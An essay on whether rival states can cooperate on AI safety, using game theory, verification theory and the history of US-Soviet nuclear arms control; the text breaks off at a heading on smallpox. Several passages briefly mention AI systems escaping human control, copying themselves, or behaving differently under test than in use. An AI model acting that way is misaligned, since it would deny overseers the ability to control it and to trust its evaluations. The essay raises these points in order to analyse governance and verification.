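# AI safety cooperation with states that hold opposed governance values

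## What the disagreement is, and why rivals sometimes cooperate anyway

AI safety cooperation is work that governments do jointly or in parallel to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It is hardest between states with opposed governance values. Governance values are a government's views on the proper use of power, including which rights people have, what the state may censor, whom it may watch, and how far outsiders may interfere in its affairs. The governments of China and Russia differ widely from the United States and its allies on most of these questions. But China also builds some of the most capable AI models in the world, and the damage from an accident or a misused model would not stay in the country where it began. The question is therefore whether such states can cooperate on AI safety, and which dangers they can work on.

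Whether rival governments agree about AI safety depends on the danger in question. Whatever its views on free speech, no government wants a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, to teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. Nor does any government gain from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. But if a chatbot explained what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, a Chinese regulator would treat that as a safety failure, while an American one would see nothing wrong.

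"Cooperation" can also involve very different amounts of work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which rates four areas of safety research by the risk of sharing them, divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, several parties state shared views or goals and pursue them separately. The paper's example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a shared intent but agreed to no joint activity. In collaboration, the parties carry out a joint activity towards a shared goal, as when the US and UK AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) ran a testing exercise together. Coordination requires little, since a government can sign a statement and change nothing at home. Rivals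 also have the modest option of narrow technical cooperation, which deals with one defined hazard or method and requires no agreement on political values.

Governments have a conflict of values when they disagree about what is right, as they do over censorship, and a conflict of interests when each wants something that only one can have, such as the lead in AI. American export controls on advanced chips mostly reflect a conflict of interests. Bucknall and colleagues describe them as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage, and Washington would probably guard that advantage against a democratic China too. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, mixed values and interests in a single interview. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into its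 AI rules and "roll those out to the world". He also said, in a remark about the American lead rather than values, that he did not think there would be any talks with China if China were ahead.

### What each government says AI governance is for

The Chinese government's account has changed little since it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. According to the Foreign Ministry's text, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups". The initiative also strongly asserts sovereignty. As quoted in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". That wording could cover a foreign chatbot that talks freely about Chinese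 politics.

Later texts add more about safety. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes respect for national sovereignty and "ensuring safety and controllability" among its principles. It names the UN as the main channel and calls for risk testing, shared information about threats and emergency response. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) calls for early-warning systems and AI that is "always under human control". In the same passage, Xi opposes "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about measures like the American chip controls, though he names no country.

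*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, argues that the United States and Europe start from the individual, while developing countries consider individual rights and the public interest together and care more about a fair chance to develop. It accuses "certain countries" of repeatedly issuing export controls, bypassing the UN to form small clubs, and trying to export a single standard of values. It is unclear how official this view is. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it.

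Russia's leaders have talked about AI mostly in terms of sovereignty and competition. The goals of the national AI strategy that Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019 are better living standards, national security and public order, and a competitive economy with a leading place in AI worldwide. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, Putin complained that Western search engines and generative models ignore or "cancel" Russian culture, and he called a foreign monopoly in AI unacceptable. He was warning there about foreign influence, not about AI systems escaping their operators' control.

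American officials present AI governance as a matter of growth and leadership. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". The administration wanted partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Datoc's *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the aim as undisputed global leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, said the speed of AI's development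 did not justify international control, according to RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies among its tasks.

By autumn 2026 the US government was the one most openly opposed to global rules. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) described China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's stance even with Xi's. This contrast should not be overread, because Beijing gives up little by supporting UN oversight as long as nobody proposes to send inspectors. The American refusal of global rules also did not rule out a bilateral deal. In November Bessent announced a dialogue with China on testing advanced models, while warning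 in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) that "our interests will not always coincide".

### One Chinese word for safety and security

When Chinese and American officials both endorse "AI safety", they may be endorsing different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some translators write "safety/security". Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that the word can refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in English, to the cybersecurity of AI models, or to "content security for sensitive political topics". Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, adds that it can also mean stability.

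The political sense of "state security" is established in Party usage. According to Hellström's *Security*, the term means consolidating the Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad, and it includes cultural security and social stability. The same idea appears in technical documents. *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"*, translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, lists risks to "political system security" from AI's use in public opinion among the technology's national security risks.

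Western critics see this as a reason for caution. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, but key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* goes further and finds that the official definition puts the regime's security first. Its examples are AI-enabled policing, courts where AI helps draft indictments, and prisons where cameras monitor inmates' emotions. If *anquan* means protecting the regime in these ways, a Western government that helps China improve AI safety may be helping its police.

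There is some evidence that "controllable" now also refers to keeping AI under human control. In July 2026 Xi used the phrase *anquan kekong*, which his official translators rendered as "secure and controllable". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllable" has at various times meant political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But she also found in the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that he meant the worry about misaligned goals common among Western safety researchers. Four months later 青原 came much closer to that worry, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

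Two governments that promise to keep AI "safe" have promised different things, so people drafting an agreement do better to avoid the word. A promise to test whether a model can help make a pathogen is much less ambiguous.

### Why rivals cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues take their reasons for cooperation between rivals from game theory, and none of the reasons depends on goodwill.

Some dangers are too big or cross borders too easily for one state to manage. The United States and China have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, for example, because criminals move the money between countries. 青原 makes the same case for AI with incidents from 2026: automated attacks on city water and power systems that investigators traced to several countries, and flaws in widely used open-source models that hurt companies in dozens of countries while governments worked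 under incompatible disclosure rules. Yet the essay recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" topics such as climate warnings and disaster relief, on the theory that small successes build trust. Those topics may be easier to agree on, but starting with them leaves the shared danger for later.

Rivals also fear a war or crisis that neither intended. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, which made a rival's forces easier to assess. The observed country could inspect the plane's sensors first. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice, are simpler, and they lower the chance of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. Bessent gave this reason for the American dialogue with China, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

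A leading state also has an interest in making its rival's technology safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet launch would have hit America, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a technique that stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval on the same terms. But unlike permissive action links, which do not make warheads more powerful, many AI safety techniques also make models more useful. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour.

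Rivals also sometimes cooperate to share costs, as on the International Space Station, or to gain an advantage over each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. A Chinese official who hears an American proposal to limit the largest AI training runs has to ask whether it would freeze the American lead, and an American who hears a Chinese call for open sharing of AI technology has to ask whether it would help China catch up. In either case, the people making the proposal might be sincerely concerned about the danger and also be serving their own interests.

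Some analysts think cooperating with rivals is naive. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile opponents will limit the capabilities they need for their political goals. It also accuses Washington of declining to act on violations in order to protect the negotiating process, and of still keeping agreements that the other side has dropped.

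### When a pact between rivals holds

The prisoner's dilemma, a textbook model, shows how much of this objection depends on detection. In each round, two governments choose whether to keep a pact or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a government does better by cheating whatever the other side does, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if the other keeps the pact, and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats.

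Repetition can change the answer. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. Suppose that each side keeps the pact until it sees the other cheat, and from then on cheats for ever. Keeping the pact is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The pact holds if

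3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ³. The weight δ must then be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. With ten unseen rounds, it must be at least 0.93.

For a government with a δ of 0.75, keeping the pact is worth 12. Cheating is worth 8 if the other side notices after one round, and 13.25 if it notices after three. So the same government, with the same values and the same opinion of its rival, will keep the pact if cheating would be noticed quickly but cheat if it wouldn't. This is the argument for verification, the procedures by which one party checks another's claims about its weapons, chips or AI systems.

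One can also read δ as the chance that there will be a next round. A government that expects the first country with much stronger AI to win permanently has little reason to care about later rounds. With δ that low, the pact fails even with quick detection.

The model has two equal players, but real agreements involve many states and the companies that build AI models. Its payoffs never change, though the gain from cheating on an AI pact might grow every year. It also leaves out false accusations, even though a single mistaken alarm would end cooperation permanently under its rules. Punishment is automatic in the model, but the National Institute for Public Policy denies that this is true of Washington. Even when δ is high enough for cooperation to last, mutual cheating is also a stable outcome, so the model shows that a pact can last but not how to begin one. The model also assumes that checking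 on the other side is free and does no harm.

### The price of inspection

Checking compliance can do harm. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes the technical problem as how adversaries can prove compliance without making themselves easier to spy on. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory on this problem. They think fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state could always let in enough inspectors to settle the matter. In their account, states refuse because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

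A deal therefore has to pass two tests. Inspection must reveal enough that cheating does not pay, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little of military use that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which is the security requirement. In their model one state may arm in secret and the other watches. The arming state resists the temptation to cheat secretly if

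δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort under way. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it gets under punishment, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what it could gain by cheating.

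More inspection raises τ and so makes honesty more attractive, but it may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. A deal is therefore possible only if the least inspection that deters cheating is no more than the most that is safe to allow. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and would not require perfect inspection.

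Their clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured anyone, and the 2003 war followed. The difficulty also arose among democracies between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The arms races that the two authors study, including the Cold War one, make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off need not have caused all of that arming, but it was evidently not rare.

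Governance values affect how much a state risks by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites to one where the government controls the press and the military owns the facilities and helps keep the regime in power. The first has little left to hide from inspectors, while the second risks exposing corruption, economic weakness or dissent in the ranks. A government that censors may therefore refuse inspectors more often than its rival without being more dishonest.

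AI also looks like a hard case technically. The trade-off is worse for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, which is why the paper predicts that cyber weapons will be harder to limit than warships. A trained model is a computer file, and a data centre that runs a weapons program can run a shopping site the next day. American openness would help less than hoped, because private companies hold the relevant secrets and guard them from each other, let alone from Chinese inspectors. A hotline would not require access to models, data centres or company secrets.

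## Nuclear safety and arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline. Neither government considered the other's political system legitimate. Soviet doctrine held that capitalism was doomed, and Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. Even so, between 1963 and 1990 they went from exchanging telegrams to letting each other's weapons scientists place instruments a few metres from a nuclear device before it exploded.

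### Telegrams, locks and warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter line, which ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Both encrypted their messages with a machine that a Norwegian firm sold commercially, so neither had to reveal its own closely guarded ciphers. Each government made the code tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy.

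The hotline between Washington and Moscow was easy to accept because it obliged neither government to answer or tell the truth. It proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American carrier aircraft flying towards the area were going only to investigate the attack. The same reasoning would support a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents.

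Permissive action links, the coded locks on warheads, came next. According to the better-documented account, Washington shared only the idea of the locks, not the "basic designs" that Bucknall and colleagues describe. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed them in a public speech at Ann Arbor in December 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. Knowing that a rival locks its warheads does not help anyone build a warhead or pick a lock. It is hard to tell how much the hint changed Soviet practice, because Moscow already kept its warheads under tight central control. Such sharing was also possible only briefly, since engineers built later locks so deep into the weapon that explaining the lock would have meant explaining the warhead.

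Soviet and American crews risked collisions at sea by shadowing each other closely and flying low over each other's decks. They also aimed guns at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required both sides to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and shining searchlights at their bridges, to use agreed signals, and to give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Naval officers rather than diplomats met every year to review complaints.

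The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, whose positions both navies wanted to hide. It also set no minimum distance between ships and did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. It helped in October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets watched each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. But it could not settle a dispute about sovereignty. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Washington claimed a right of passage through Soviet coastal waters and Moscow denied that right.

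### From satellites to inspectors

Limits on weapons need more checking than rules of conduct. To verify the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, each side relied on satellites and other means that it operated from outside the other's territory, and both promised not to interfere with them. Each side could use satellites to count silos and submarines but not to see inside a canister, and it could easily lose track of a missile that moved on a truck.

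The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government handed over a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors then checked the lists at the bases, watched crews destroy the missiles, and could return at short notice. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so the Americans could measure and X-ray what left the factory, but they could not go inside.

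The treaty also kept inspectors away from warheads. Before destroying a missile, each side could remove and keep its nuclear device and guidance system. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles without either learning how the other built its nuclear weapons.

The American government had first asked for much more, including short-notice inspections of any suspect site. When the Soviet government proved willing to accept intrusive inspection, the American government reduced its demands. Intelligence agencies and weapons contractors did not want Soviet officers inspecting American plants, and some allies did not want them in their plants either. The conflict between verifying compliance and exposing one's own side, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory, also constrained the more open government.

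### A limit of 150 kilotons

The most intrusive step served a rather unambitious treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed, but it is partisan, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that was campaigning for a complete test ban.

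The head of the American arms control agency reportedly recommended a 75-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and Nixon reportedly proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev recalls that the delegations had left the figure for the two leaders to settle, and that he expected 100, 200 or 300.

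Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the American figures, so ease of checking probably did not determine which one was chosen. The chosen limit suited the weapons programmes, and the treaty was easy to sign partly because it prevented so little. Large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an Arctic island where it could test much bigger bombs, so a cap constrained the United States little and removed a Soviet advantage. The treaty also did not take effect until 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested warheads of two to seven times the coming limit and collected the data it needed for its next generation of missiles.

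The Senate did not consent to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for 16 years, though both governments said they were observing it. Jimmy Carter withdrew it in favour of a complete ban, which he never achieved. In the 1980s the argument was about whether anyone could tell a 150-kiloton explosion, the largest the treaty allowed, from a larger one.

### Two ways to measure an explosion

The older method uses earthquake science. Stations around the world record the seismic waves from a test, average them into a magnitude M, and convert that into a yield q, in kilotons, with a formula drawn from past explosions of known size:

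M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B come from past tests, mostly in Nevada. The correction is needed because the hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the colder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known about the effect since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well.

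In the 1970s officials put the uncertainty in estimates of a test's yield at a "factor of two". If a test had a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Reagan's Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have a true yield of 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 or below, and about the same chance of appearing to exceed 600. A government therefore could not plan a weapons programme that relied on its tests being underestimated by that much.

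Combining several kinds of seismic wave would have narrowed the range. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z).

If K is 2, averaging two methods reduces the factor to about 1.6, and averaging three reduces it to about 1.5. This calculation covers only random error. Averaging can't remove the error from a wrong bias correction, because that error shifts every estimate in the same direction.

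The American correction to estimates of Soviet test yields was wrong, or at least deliberately skewed. In 1977 the Air Force's reviewers agreed that they needed a correction but recommended about half of what the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. From 1981 the executive branch repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but the scatter was what one would expect from tests at or below the limit, since about half of all estimates for a legal 150-kiloton test will exceed 150.

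The obvious remedy was for the two countries to exchange the true yields of some past tests and use them to calibrate the formula. The 1974 treaty provided for this exchange, but only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements that the exchange would have improved. Soviet secrecy also contributed to the impasse, since Moscow had long resisted foreign instruments and inspectors on its soil.

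Reagan's preferred alternative was CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The physicist F. K. Lamb describes such shock-wave methods as more intrusive than seismic ones. They require foreigners to work next to the weapon.

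The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. Van der Vink and Paine object that a one-metre error in placing the cable would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, and that seismic methods would do about as well with equally good information about the site. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reached the same view in 1988, and a small later test supported it. After a Soviet journal published the yields of past explosions, estimates based on signals from four of them, recorded far away in Norway, matched the published yields to within 30 per cent.

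CORRTEX needs advance notice and a hole at the right spot, so it cannot detect a secret test and is useless for verifying a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw these limitations as advantages, because time spent on CORRTEX would hold off demands for a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons scientists may have welcomed CORRTEX for the same reason.

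### The scientists who went first

Scientists had been discussing seismic monitoring of Soviet tests for a quarter of a century. In 1957, researchers from both blocs met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences became the best-known Track II dialogue of the Cold War, a term for talks between people who do not formally represent their governments. At a 1962 conference, American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations on each other's territory to record explosions without the need to admit inspectors. Khrushchev offered to accept a few, but the governments could not agree on how many inspections should accompany them. In 1963 they settled for banning tests everywhere except underground.

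American negotiators revived the idea in 1979, proposing a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted within months. After the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, the United States tightened its controls on technology exports and withdrew the equipment it had offered.

It took a private group to get seismic instruments into the Soviet Union. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC later recounted that in October 1985 Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners set up seismometers around Semipalatinsk. Cochran was already promoting such a project, and in May 1986 he negotiated the agreement he describes in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). By July, seismologists from the University of California had installed about a dozen devices in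 the hills of Kazakhstan, according to *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

A seismometer at that distance records shaking but reveals nothing about what is inside a bomb, so Moscow gave away very little by allowing one. The Soviet Union had also stopped testing under a moratorium it declared in August 1985. It had invited Washington to join and had good reason to show that foreigners could verify a ban. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House refused, while still faulting the seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory.

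### Nevada and Semipalatinsk, 1988

The governments' own project began in Geneva in 1987, when weapons specialists joined the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the dispute by testing the methods on real explosions. Each side would set off one nuclear device at its own test site, and both would measure the explosion. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

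The agreement for the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment ran to 105 pages, and much of it restricted what the visiting teams could do. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes how 45 Soviet personnel worked at the Nevada Test Site that summer. Americans could not enter the orange fence around the Soviet trailers without an invitation. A second fence enclosed the cables linking the Soviet instruments to the bomb, and signs warned that guards could shoot. Each side could search the other's luggage. In July, Soviet inspectors opened crates that three Americans had packed at Semipalatinsk and found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock. Moscow complained and the State Department kept the three from returning, but the experiment continued.

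The two governments exchanged more than they ever had. Each supplied the yield, location and geology of five past tests, and rock cores from its test areas. Troy Wade, a senior official at the US Energy Department, said that the Americans had never seen Soviet yields before. The agreement was also meant to protect weapon designs. Shock-wave instruments close to a bomb can record the timing of events inside it, which would tell an expert something about how it works. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calls the effort to allow only the permitted measurement "a great intellectual game" in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*.

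In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade*, Wade recalls intelligence agents in both delegations. Hecker thought his own conversations with the Soviet scientists were worth millions as intelligence. Each government knew the other would be gathering information, and had decided that what it would learn justified what it might reveal. A sceptic could still take this as proof that joint projects are a cover for spying.

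The Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet one on 14 September. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent breach of the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, of a kind American officials called unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. If 140 was right, CORRTEX was at most 16 per cent too high, well within its claimed error. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the limit. It was probably correct, but it was relying on an allowance for measurement error that the US government had denied the Soviet tests.

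### What the experiment achieved

Negotiators spent the next two years writing verification rules based on the experiment. The protocol allowed both shock-wave and seismic measurement of large tests. In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the old accusation, reporting only that "past evidence suggested" breaches. The Senate consented unanimously to the treaty on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December.

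The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with the ratification. Van der Vink and Paine would give it less credit, because they think the obstacle had always been successive administrations' desire to continue testing. Hecker, who did not share this criticism of the administration, says the treaty was "irrelevant" by the time it was ratified. Its negotiators had argued about the size of the canister around a bomb while the Cold War was ending.

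The evidence suggests that the experiment removed a technical excuse and gave senators results to cite. But it worked because Mikhail Gorbachev and Reagan already wanted an agreement, so the same measurements would probably have changed nothing in 1983.

The contacts outlasted the dispute. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, became Russia's atomic energy minister in 1992, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for more than 20 years. This cooperation eventually faded. In 2013 both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the experiment's 25th anniversary. For the 30th, in 2018, there was "official silence on both sides", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, and veterans of the experiment wrote to each other instead.

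### A real violation, and treaties that lapsed

While Washington was accusing Moscow, on weak evidence, of oversized nuclear tests, it caught a real violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help to guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, and in 1987 let members of the US Congress walk around the unfinished building. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union later took it down.

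The Soviet Union cheated by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, which critics of arms control still cite. Satellites detected the radar years before it could have worked, and the United States refused to conclude a treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviets gave it up. The dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests went worse, because poor measurement allowed a false accusation against the Soviets to persist for most of a decade. Verification therefore has to be accurate enough to confirm compliance as well as detect violations.

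Most of the treaties that limited weapons are now gone. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections under New START, the 2010 agreement that capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty, which AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* describes as the last nuclear arms pact between the two countries, expired in February 2026. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which never limited either side's forces, remain in place.

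Nuclear security work between the United States and China has also shrunk. The two governments opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, writes that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement". Chinese and American specialists met at the centre in July 2026, but for an unofficial (Track II) dialogue.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it and announced no talks on limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.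 Even Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who was sympathetic, said the meeting might at best begin a process. Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026) lists the other areas of agreement as UN reform, fuel production and immunity for state officials.

The difference in arsenal size could explain China's reluctance without reference to its values. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so equal limits would mean a huge Chinese build-up or huge cuts by the other two.

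### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Arms control relied on counting physical objects. The INF Treaty specified which missiles had to be destroyed, and inspectors could watch crews destroy the last one. Inspectors could not confirm in the same way that the last copy of an AI model had been deleted. If the developer has released the model's weights openly, so that anyone can download and run it, thousands of copies may exist beyond the reach of any government. The chips and data centres that train the largest models are closer to missiles in this respect, because they are physical and hard to hide.

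The American and Soviet governments owned their warheads and could order their laboratories to open a test site. Even so, American contractors helped narrow the inspections under the INF Treaty. Most leading AI models, however, belong to private companies, so an American president who promised to let Chinese inspectors examine one would first have to persuade or compel its owner.

Limits are harder to write for a general-purpose technology such as AI. The 1974 cap on nuclear tests was set in kilotons, a unit both countries understood in the same way. They gave up very little by accepting it, since civilian services did not depend on large tests. There is no such unit for the danger of an AI model, and the skill that helps a model design a vaccine may also help it design a pathogen. A cap on general capability would therefore require both countries to give up things they badly want.

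The Joint Verification Experiment is less open to these objections than the treaties are, because the two sides measured one agreed property of a secret object and did not have to count anything. They kept the rest hidden, which is roughly what a government would want from a joint test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But a model is harder to test than an explosion, which releases a fixed amount of energy. A model may behave differently under test than in use, and its owner can change it the next day. Joint testing of models would also have to move much faster than the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which took 16 years to get from signature to ratification, because a frontier model is usually out of date within a year.

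## Smallpox, laboratory safety and the ban on biological weapons

American and Soviet doctors helped eradicate smallpox while their governments argued about nuclear tests. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for most of two decades. Soviet governance values changed little over this period, so they cannot by themselves explain why Moscow kept its commitments on smallpox but broke the treaty.

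### How smallpox ended

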